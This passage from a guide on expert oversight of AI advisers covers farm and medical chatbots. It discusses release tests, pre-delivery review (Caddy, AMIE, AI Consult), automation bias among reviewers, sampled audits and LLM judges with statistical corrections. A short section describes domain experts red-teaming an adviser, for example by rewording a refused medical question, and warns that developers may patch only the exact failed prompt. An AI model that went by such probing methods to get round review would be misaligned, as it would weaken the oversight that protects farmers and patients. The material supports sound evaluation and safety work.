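A few excellent answers can also raise an average enough to hide many poor ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria, the doctors' average. An answer earns one point for the tenth criterion it meets and one for each after that, up to 21 points for meeting all 30. This method lowered the score of the best model, GPT-5.2, from 52.1% to 32.9%. Zheng and colleagues warn against using the result to decide whether a model is safe to deploy, because criteria about dangerous drugs count no more than any others.

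### The release decision

Severe errors need a separate rule. Suppose one version of a farm adviser averages 85% but makes four severe errors on 200 high-risk questions, while another averages 80% and makes none. If farmers ask 10,000 such questions a month, the version with the higher average could give about 200 dangerous answers in that time. The team should release the version that made no severe errors, or release neither.

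A test that finds no severe errors doesn't prove that the adviser is safe. If one answer in 100 contained a severe error, a test of 200 answers would still find none about 13% of the time. An expert should therefore keep approving or giving the answers on topics where a single error could kill someone, however well the adviser does in the test.

A reasonable release rule for the farm adviser has four parts, and the team should write it down before the final test:

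- The adviser makes no severe errors on the high-risk questions.
- Its average on ordinary questions is at least as high as the experts' own.
- No major crop, region or language falls far below the average.
- It does no worse than the version already in service.

The last two conditions matter because an overall score can rise while the answers for Swahili speakers get worse. The team also has to rerun the test after every change to the model, the prompt or the documents. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists instability after such changes as a separate risk, since a supplier's new model can alter the answers even if the adviser's code stays the same.

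Under Gren and Dobslaw's framework, technical teams can't override experts on questions of correctness. In practice, this gives the lead domain expert a veto over any topic with a severe error, while the named person at the deploying organisation can refuse the whole release for any reason. If they disagree, the organisation can launch only without the disputed topic.

A cautious expert may block every launch, since she may get the blame for a bad answer but not for a missing one. To block a launch, she should have to point to a severe error from the agreed list or get a second expert to confirm a new kind of severe error. She should also have to consider what farmers will do without the adviser. But she shouldn't have to prove that harm is likely, because the organisation that wants to launch can more easily pay for more tests.

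### Trying to make the adviser fail

Ordinary questions seldom expose the worst failures, so experts should also spend some time trying to provoke them, which is called red-teaming. Security specialists usually do this by attacking the software, but a domain expert knows which innocent-looking questions could lead to dangerous answers. An agronomist might tell the adviser that a neighbour doubles the dose, use a local name that two pests share, or ask about a product that the government banned last month. A doctor might reword a question about stopping a medicine after the adviser has refused to answer it.

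Zhou suggests a separate set of tests for each type of risk: checked questions for factual errors, prompts designed to draw out harmful or out-of-scope advice, and tests for privacy leaks or for worse answers to some groups of people. If a farm adviser stores no personal data, testers can keep the privacy tests short and use the time to test its advice on pesticides.

Each failure an expert finds becomes a new test question with its own rubric. These questions belong with the high-risk set because they are much harder than ordinary ones, and including them in the overall average would lower it without reflecting typical performance. If an expert finds a severe failure just before launch, the team should hold the topic back, fix the problem and test it again rather than wait for the next version of the test set.

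Developers may correct the adviser only on the exact question it failed. If it gave a dangerous answer about doubling the dose on maize, they could add an instruction about maize and pass the retest, even though the adviser still fails the same question about beans. The expert should write several variants of each failed question, give the developers one and keep the others hidden. The AIEP team kept its entire question set private for a similar reason, since a model that has trained on the questions can do well on them without advising farmers any better.

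## Having experts check answers before they are used

In pre-delivery review, an expert checks an individual answer before the user receives it or acts on it. A release test only estimates how often the adviser goes wrong, while a reviewer can stop a bad answer before a farmer or patient acts on it. But review takes a lot of expert time, and reviewers miss many errors.

### What the reviewer sees and does

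When a farmer asks what to spray on her maize, the reviewer's screen should show the question, the draft answer, its sources and the facts the farmer left out. Without a list of those missing facts, "mix one capful per tank" looks complete, and the reviewer may not notice that nobody asked how big the tank is.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten outpatient doctors helped Google design a review screen for a medical adviser. The doctors wanted the full transcript of the patient's conversation as well as a summary they could edit. The finished screen has the transcript on the left, the summary in the middle and the proposed message to the patient on the right.

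The reviewer can approve the draft, edit it, reject it or take over and deal with the user directly. Taking over is the hardest option to provide because the reviewer needs a way to reach the user. Google's screen let physicians approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. In later interviews, the physicians said they had wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or arrange urgent care, and Vedadi and colleagues think some might have decided differently with those options. A reviewer who can't ask the user for a missing fact has to guess it or reject a draft that may have been fine.

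The system should store the question, the draft, the sources, the model version, the reviewer's decision and the final text. When the reviewer edits or rejects a draft, she should pick a reason from a short list, such as "wrong dose" or "missing fact", so the team can count them. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh's guidelines for officials who use chatbots, suggests spotting rubber-stamping by requiring approvers to show what they checked and what changed, and sending the work back if they can't. An agronomist wouldn't have time to write a note on every answer, but she could tick each figure she has compared with its source.

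If no expert is free to check an answer, the system must never send it unapproved just because time has run out. It should tell the user when to expect a reply, offer an approved general answer if one exists, and give an emergency contact for urgent questions. Vedadi and colleagues describe two services that handle this differently. At Mo, a medical chat service, a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. ASHABot, which serves community health workers in India, passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. These replies improve the knowledge base, so fewer questions should need a vote later.

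A 15-minute limit requires spare staff. If a reviewer takes three minutes per answer on average, she can check 20 an hour. A standard formula for queues gives the average wait, in hours, before she starts on a question:

wait = λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ))

Here λ is the number of questions that arrive per hour and μ is the number she can check in that time. The formula assumes that questions arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. With 12 questions an hour, the average wait is about four and a half minutes. With 18, she can still keep up, but the average wait is 27 minutes. A team that plans to keep its reviewers busy 90% of the time will therefore often miss the limit.

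### Caddy: a supervisor approves the draft

Citizens Advice, a network of British charities, helps people with problems such as debt, housing and benefits. Its offices in Greater Manchester worked with a government AI team to build Caddy, which answers questions from advisers rather than from clients. An adviser types a question into the office's chat software. Caddy searches Citizens Advice's own guidance and GOV.UK, then drafts an answer with links. According to Stanford Law School, a supervisor can edit the draft and press thumbs up or thumbs down. The adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it, according to the developers' guide, *Introducing Caddy*. Otherwise, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments.

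This arrangement gives two people a chance to catch a mistake. The supervisor knows the guidance, and the adviser, who is talking to the client, can ask about anything the draft assumes.

The government's case study, *Caddy*, reports early results from a randomised trial. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts without changes, and an approved answer came back in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem. But the 80% figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a supervisor who misses an error also passes the draft on. Someone else would have to check the approved answers to find out how many were wrong.

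Caddy had reached six offices at the time of that case study. By September 2026 it was in more than 40, with over 70 on a waiting list, according to the government page *Building better frontline services*. In the earlier case study, people always checked the answers before advisers saw them, but the newer page describes Caddy as sending answers for human checks "when needed". The page doesn't explain what triggers a check.

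Checking only some answers may be sensible, since SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) reports that one of Caddy's aims was to reduce the demands on supervisors. But the early results come from a version in which supervisors approved every answer, so they don't show that selective checking is as safe.

### Guardrailed AMIE: the physician reviews later

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text. Vedadi and colleagues tested a "guardrailed" version that collects the patient's history but may not offer a diagnosis or treatment. A second model checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice. AMIE then writes a medical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reviews all this after the interview, when she has time, and the patient gets no diagnosis until she approves one.

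In the test, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times: with AMIE, with an early-career doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. They accepted AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios, compared with 80% for the early-career doctors. Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier study.

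The benefit of the reviewers' edits is less clear. The edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of the 60 scenarios, and made it worse in 13 (21.7%). Reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, but independent physicians who compared the notes before and after editing found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans.

Vedadi and colleagues point out that the reviewers sometimes edited for brevity or billing, which the independent physicians may not have valued. So the ratings may miss some of what the reviewers contributed. The exercise was also unfamiliar, and the reviewers found it mentally tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long. Even so, an edit is new advice that can be wrong, and most review systems have nobody to check it.

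*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up in which 100 real patients used AMIE before their appointments at a Boston clinic. This version did suggest possible diagnoses, so a physician watched every conversation live. The physician had to stop the conversation if someone seemed at risk of harm, if AMIE caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation. On three occasions they added something, including a correction when AMIE referred to a past operation as upcoming.

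Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. Live supervision also needs a physician throughout every conversation, so it suits the first weeks of a service better than routine use.

The patients' own physicians were meant to read the transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to. A team that relies on review should therefore measure how often it happens.

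### AI Consult: the model comments on the expert's decision

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has the model check the clinician instead. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. As she fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult checks her notes and shows a green tick, a yellow bell she can open, or a red pop-up she has to acknowledge. She still makes every decision. Patients don't have to wait for a reviewer, and the model costs about four US cents per visit.

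*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the several attempts Penda needed to get this right. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button for advice and did so in only about 60% of visits. The team also tried checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so the team relaxed the threshold to keep staff from learning to ignore them.

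Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Several authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which supplies the model.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that followed, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms or a missed diagnosis. The failure rate was 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. A modest benefit is possible but unproven, partly because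 the trial was only large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate.

A panel of physicians found that officers who had the tool wrote better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. A better plan may not change much within two weeks if the patient would have recovered anyway.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians often set aside good advice rather than accepting it without question.

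One possible explanation is that people tend to keep whatever is already on the screen. With Caddy this is the model's draft, and with AI Consult it is the clinician's own plan. Some clinicians may also have had reasons that the panel couldn't see, such as a patient who couldn't pay for the recommended test.

AI Consult also offers some evidence on whether experts lose their skills. In the first study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used the tool, which suggests that they learned from it. Part of the drop may just reflect clinicians learning to fill in the boxes it checked. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could still erode skills. Unlike a supervisor who only approves drafts, a clinician using AI Consult at least keeps practising, because she decides before the model comments.

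### How often reviewers accept a wrong answer

Reviewers are prone to automation bias, and a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, shows how strong it can be. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms and believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms they rated correctly:

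| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. Reviewers in practice may behave differently, since the researchers chose the suggestions and made an unusually large share of them wrong.

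Doctors who use language models can also be misled by their errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower, so such training doesn't remove the problem.

Showing a model's sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered questions about skin disease on their own. They then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

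In 48 cases the model was wrong and the physician had at first been right. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and the difference may partly reflect how hard the questions were. But a reviewer who checks only whether the cited page appears to agree with the draft can easily give up a correct answer.

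Time pressure may make experts' mistakes bigger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and from wrong to right in 29. Under time pressure, the rate of right-to-wrong switches was about the same, but the estimates were further off.

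Telling reviewers to distrust computers probably won't help much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. Readers may be drawn towards a finished answer from any source.

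One trial in ordinary clinics, however, found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and software could barely tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. But these doctors could question and examine the patient themselves, which someone reviewing drafts usually can't do. The notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

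### What a day of review achieves

This example uses assumed numbers to compare the time reviewers spend with the errors they catch. An adviser gives 1,000 answers a day, and 4% of them are wrong. A reviewer needs three minutes per answer and catches 60% of the errors in the answers she reviews. The team can review every answer or only the riskiest 20%, which contain 70% of the errors.

| | No review | Review everything | Review the riskiest 20% |
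|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time per day | None | 50 hours | 10 hours |
| Errors the reviewers see | None | 40 | 28 |
| Errors they catch | None | 24 | About 17 |
| Wrong answers that reach users | 40 (4.0%) | 16 (1.6%) | About 23 (2.3%) |
| The same, if reviewers also spoil 1% of good answers | 40 (4.0%) | About 26 (2.6%) | About 25 (2.5%) |

Full review needs six or seven people working full time, and it stops only about seven more errors a day than selective review. That advantage disappears if reviewers spoil even one good answer in 100, because they handle 960 good answers under full review and only 172 under selective review.

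Assuming that experts introduce errors in 1% of the answers they edit may not be too pessimistic. Google's reviewers made the diagnosis worse in about a fifth of scenarios, although a slightly worse diagnosis isn't always a wrong one. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians distrusted some correct outputs and trusted some wrong ones. A team should measure its own rate by having a second expert compare a sample of drafts with the edited versions.

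The 40 hours that selective review saves could be used to check the risky answers better. If a second reviewer checks the same 200 answers and also catches 60% of the errors, the two together catch 84%, provided they miss errors independently. About 16 wrong answers then reach users, the same number as with full review, but the work takes 20 hours instead of 50. In practice, both reviewers may believe the same persuasive draft, so the gain will be smaller. The second reviewer shouldn't see that the first has approved the answer.

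Selective review also depends on how well the software picks out the risky answers. If the 20% it picks contain only 40% of the errors, about 30 wrong answers a day reach users instead of 23. Nobody will notice the extra errors unless experts also audit a sample of the answers that skipped review. Experts still need to review every answer on topics where a single error could kill someone, whatever the software predicts.

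### When the model is better than its reviewer

Review lowers the number of wrong answers only when

e × c > (1 − e) × s

where e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and s is the share of good drafts that she spoils. In the example e is 4% and c is 60%, so review helps as long as she spoils less than 2.5% of the good drafts. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, the limit falls to about 0.6%. A reviewer who spoils 1% would then raise the share of wrong answers from 1% to about 1.4%, though she is no worse at her job than before.

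Experiments suggest this is a real risk. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of written cases, while others used only their normal resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

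Physicians benefited more from AI help in later trials. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks in a 2025 trial, and physicians made better diagnoses with AI help in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. But physicians working with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, the combination did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations worked best on creative tasks and on tasks where people outperformed the AI. Where people were worse than the AI, giving them the final decision tended to lower performance. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*,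 gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

These averages cover many kinds of tasks and AI systems, and few of the experiments resembled a supervisor approving drafts. The comparison is also demanding, because a combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the expert alone. But the results undermine the idea that adding an expert always makes an answer safer.

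One of the three main replies is that the expert knows local facts that no test includes, such as whether a patient can afford the treatment. In the Boston study, other physicians rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but found the doctors' more practical and more cost-effective.

Medguard, a British government project on prescribing, found a similar weakness when it tested an AI system on real patient records. Experts reviewed 277 cases. The system detected all the known prescribing problems, but it found every relevant issue and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. It struggled mainly with reasoning about the patient's circumstances rather than with medical knowledge.

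Local knowledge is the best reason to have experts review answers, but review only works if the reviewer has that knowledge. An agronomist who knows the district can tell that no shop there sells the recommended product, while a supervisor in the capital who sees only an English translation has no information that the model lacks. If the missing fact is the same for everyone, such as what the shops stock, adding it to the document collection once takes less work than having reviewers correct the answers every day.

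Another reply is that some decisions need a person with authority. A model can't sign a prescription, and only an official can award a benefit. Vedadi and colleagues designed guardrailed AMIE around this requirement because diagnosis and treatment are regulated work. The requirement is a good reason to have someone sign, but it doesn't show that signing improves the answer.

The remaining reply is that the user needs someone accountable, who can explain the advice, correct it and put things right. This is a strong argument for naming a responsible person, but it is unfair to choose a reviewer who had no real chance to spot the error.

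When the model is better on average, the reviewer's job should be narrower. She can check local facts and legal limits, and stop anything on the list of severe errors. If she wants to change something else, such as a diagnosis, a second expert should review the change. The team could also copy AI Consult and have another model comment on her edits before the answer goes out.

### Helping reviewers catch more errors

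If the reviewer decides before seeing the model's draft, the draft can't shape her initial opinion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance on AI, but it's only a partial remedy. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, and they still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the model was wrong.

Writing a full answer before seeing each draft would use up most of the time the model saves. The reviewer can instead write down only the decisive point, such as the product and the dose. If the draft differs on that point, she has to find out why before she can approve it.

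**Asking specific questions.** "Check this" invites the reviewer to read the draft and see whether it sounds right. A short list of questions makes her look for particular faults:

- Which facts about the user would change this answer, and has she given them?
- Does the source state this exact dose, date or amount, for this crop or condition?
- Does any exception or newer guidance contradict it?
- Can the user get and afford what it recommends?
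- If she follows it exactly and it's wrong, what happens?

The list mentions exceptions because a source can support one sentence of an answer that is wrong overall. None of these studies compared such a list with a plain request to check, so a team should try both on the same set of drafts. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. The screen should therefore show the relevant source sentence beside each figure, since experts will rarely open a link to a 90-page manual.

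Sources also help reviewers decide which answers need the most attention. In the dermatology study, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most physicians found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% when they found none. Reviewers should check answers without a supporting source more carefully, but they still shouldn't approve the rest automatically.

A confidence signal might help in the same way. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial in which physicians see the model's general accuracy and a colour showing its confidence in each case. But a green signal on a wrong answer could reassure them as much as a convincing citation does.

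The team can plant known errors in the queue and count how many each reviewer catches. This is the most direct way to replace the assumed 60% with a measured rate. The planted answers should resemble mistakes the adviser has made before, and the system must block them from reaching users whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers should know that the team does this, but not which answers are planted.

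Judging one reviewer takes many planted errors. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%, but checking that many takes her five hours. Most teams should therefore pool the results across reviewers and use them to adjust workloads or improve the screen. They should also plant some correct answers that look odd, or reviewers may learn to score well by rejecting too much.

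**Rotation.** Moving people between tasks may keep them alert and slow the loss of skill, though none of these trials tested it. It makes more sense for an agronomist to alternate between reviewing drafts, answering questions from scratch and visiting farmers than to switch from maize to cattle, which would waste what she knows. Her own answers also let the team compare her with the model, and the visits keep her up to date on what the local shops sell.

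## Auditing a sample of answers after release

Experts have to audit a sample of the answers the adviser has already given to find out how often it errs in ordinary use, because neither expert review nor a release test measures this. The audit also gives the team a set of real mistakes to fix.

In this example, a farm adviser gives 20,000 answers a month, and its agronomists label 400 of them. At three minutes per answer, the labeling takes 20 hours, or 40 if two agronomists label each of the 400.

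### Running the audit

The experts first write down what counts as an error and what counts as a severe one. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots, describes a chatbot in Kenya that sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care. The evaluators scored this as "one tier below" the right level, but the clinical lead called it "a miss". If a team settles such disagreements after seeing the results, the error rate depends on whose definition it adopts.

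The definition of an error can also change the error rate more than tenfold. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts found at least one error in 9.3% of a customer-support agent's conversations, but a separate assessment found critical errors in only 0.7% of the segments it covered. The company had set its limit for critical errors at 5%. That limit would allow the farm adviser 1,000 critical errors a month, so a team should base its own limit on the harm an error could do.

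Software then draws the sample at random from the full log, including refusals and answers that a reviewer approved. Answers that users complained about and failures that experts went looking for go in a separate pile, because they would inflate the error rate. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that helps a person and a language model search together for another model's failures. Its users found failures on 26 topics, but those results can't be used to calculate an error rate because the users were searching for failures.

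For each answer, the auditor needs the preceding conversation and the passages the model worked from. She shouldn't see the model version, the user's rating or any earlier verdict, since each could sway her. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots on teenagers' mental health, didn't know which model they were judging or what their colleagues had said. They also recorded their own verdicts before seeing the automated ones.

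For its analysis, the team still needs the log to record which model version answered, because it may not be the version the team chose. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, studied a safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that passes some requests involving biology or chemistry to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A question about pesticides could plausibly trigger a similar filter.

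Two experts label each answer independently as correct, wrong, severely wrong or "not sure". The last option comes from the tool by Rastogi and colleagues, which collects unclear cases so that auditors can look at them together. A third expert settles disagreements, which may be few or many. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers auditing a mental-health chatbot agreed on 332 of 343 conversations. *SAFE-Teen* used finer criteria and three clinicians per conversation, and all three disagreed with one another on 46 of 658 judgements.

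If 40 hours is too much, the second agronomist can relabel every answer the first one faulted plus a random fifth of the rest. That takes about four hours instead of 20, and the random fifth shows roughly how many errors the first agronomist is missing.

### What 400 answers can show

Suppose the agronomists find six errors in the 400 answers. The estimated error rate is 1.5%, or about 300 wrong answers a month. Another random sample might have contained three errors or ten, so the team also needs a range. The Wilson interval suits rare errors:

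(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of answers sampled, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.7% to 3.2%, or 140 to 650 wrong answers a month. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.3% to 2.7%. It works badly when errors are rare, and if the sample contains no errors, it gives a range of zero to zero.

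If the team's limit is 2%, this audit can't show whether the adviser meets it. Labelling four times as many answers (1,600) and finding the same rate would narrow the interval by only about half, to roughly 1.0% to 2.2%, which still includes the limit.

Severe errors are even harder to measure because the sample will often contain none. If a share p of all answers is severely wrong, the chance that a random sample of n answers includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the upper limit on p when a sample contains no severe errors.

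| Clean answers in the sample | Severe errors could be as common as | Severe errors a month at that rate | Time for one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 150 | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 150 hours |

Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free answers. The team could collect them over seven or eight monthly audits, but only if the adviser stays the same throughout, and a supplier's update may change it.

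The team also has to choose which answers to count. Stamatis and colleagues studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found six that mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The paper puts the upper limit for missed cases at 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. This is correct, but it counts 594 conversations that had no mention of risk for Ash to miss. Six good replies out of six are compatible with Ash failing in up to 39% of the conversations where someone is at risk.

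### Sampling more of the dangerous topics

The farm adviser has the same problem with pesticides. If high-risk topics make up 5% of its traffic, a simple sample of 400 will contain only about 20 high-risk answers. A stratified sample fixes this by dividing the log into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately. Suppose the agronomists label 200 answers from each:

| | Share of traffic | Errors found | Error rate | Wrong answers a month |
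|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk topics | 5% | 10 of 200 | 5% | 50 |
| Other topics | 95% | 2 of 200 | 1% | 190 |

Simply adding up the errors gives 12 in 400, or 3%, which is far too high because the sample contains ten times the normal share of high-risk answers. The team has to weight each rate by its share of traffic:

0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.2%

The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is √(0.05² × 0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.95² × 0.01 × 0.99/200), or 0.67 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 at the same overall rate would have a standard error of 0.54 points, so this design makes the overall figure less precise.

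In return, the team learns that high-risk answers are wrong about 5% of the time, with an interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. A simple sample would probably have contained one such error, which the team might have dismissed as a fluke. A split of 100 high-risk and 300 ordinary answers is a reasonable compromise. At the same error rates, it lowers the overall standard error to 0.56 points but widens the high-risk interval to about 2.2% to 11.2%.

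### Using an LLM judge on the other answers

An LLM judge can label all 20,000 answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses the experts' labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it from the overall result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method for scientific data in general in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of all the month's answers as wrong. On the 400 answers that the agronomists also labelled, it flags 11, or 2.75%, while the agronomists fault six, or 1.5%. The judge therefore overcounts by 1.25 points on these answers, and the team subtracts that from its overall figure:

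3.0% − (2.75% − 1.5%) = 1.75%

This is slightly higher than the agronomists' 1.5%. The judge flagged a smaller share of answers in the sample than in the month as a whole, which suggests that the sampled answers happened to be slightly better than usual.

The corrected figure isn't necessarily more precise than an estimate from the agronomists' labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the corrected figure's variance, which in this example depends mainly on how often the judge and the agronomists disagree. If the judge flagged five of the six real errors, it missed one and also raised six false alarms, for a total of seven disagreements. The standard error is then 0.67 points, slightly worse than the 0.61 the team would get by ignoring the judge.

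*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge's figures a weight. A weight of zero leaves them out, and a weight of one gives the calculation above. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts', and in this example it moves the estimate to about 1.6%.

| Real errors the judge flagged | Standard error with full weight | Standard error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
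| 6 of 6 | 0.57 points | 0.42 points |
| 5 of 6 | 0.67 points | 0.49 points |
| 4 of 6 | 0.76 points | 0.53 points |

The last column is somewhat optimistic, because the team has to estimate the weight from only six errors.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many expert labels such a judge is worth:

effective labels = n ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

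N is the number of answers the judge scored, and ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. When the judge catches five of the six errors, ρ² is about 0.37, and the 400 labels give an estimate about as precise as 630 would without the judge. That saves an agronomist roughly 11 hours. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and says a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 isn't worth using.

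Arawjo also warns that a judge's close agreement with experts doesn't justify skipping the correction. In one simulation, a judge had a kappa of 0.81, which most researchers would consider excellent. But about 37% of tests on its raw scores showed a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%. For example, a judge that prefers long answers could make a wordier version of the adviser look more accurate.

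*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method's assumptions in detail. The most important is that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers the team wants to know about. If agronomists label only the answers the judge flagged, they never see the bad answers it didn't flag. The team can label more high-risk answers if it makes the correction within each stratum and then weights the results. Most versions also require the team to fix the sampling plan in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). An agronomist who finds two bad answers about maize can't then label more maize answers and add them to the calculation.

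The judge must also be independent of the labelled answers. If a developer reads the disagreements, improves the judge's prompt and runs it again on the same 400 answers, the judge will agree with the agronomists more closely on those answers than on the other 19,600. The correction will then be wrong and the interval too narrow. Developers should tune the judge on last month's labels instead. They also have to use the same judge for the whole month and give it the same kinds of information about each answer.

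Finally, the method treats the experts' labels as correct. If both agronomists believe that a withdrawn herbicide is still legal, the corrected estimate will contain their mistake. The experts also have to label enough answers to find some errors. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels for AI evaluations in general, but at an error rate of 1.5%, 30 answers would contain about half an error on average.

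### Two health chatbots in use

McGee, Parsons and colleagues, in *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women*, describe a chatbot that teaches users about sexual well-being in an app made by Flo Health. It isn't meant to diagnose anything. Its developers evaluated it in stages and exposed it to real users only after it had passed the earlier stages.

| Stage | What the team did | Result |
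|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested an LLM judge, the "Critic", on good and bad answers written by staff | 84% precision, 96% recall |
| 2 | Had clinicians review answers to invented cases | 8 of 820 inaccurate |
| 3 | Had five doctors ask typical questions and try to make the chatbot fail | 6 of 360 inaccurate |
| 4 | Released it to about 3% of eligible users and had clinicians review the conversations | 47 of 5,195 inaccurate |
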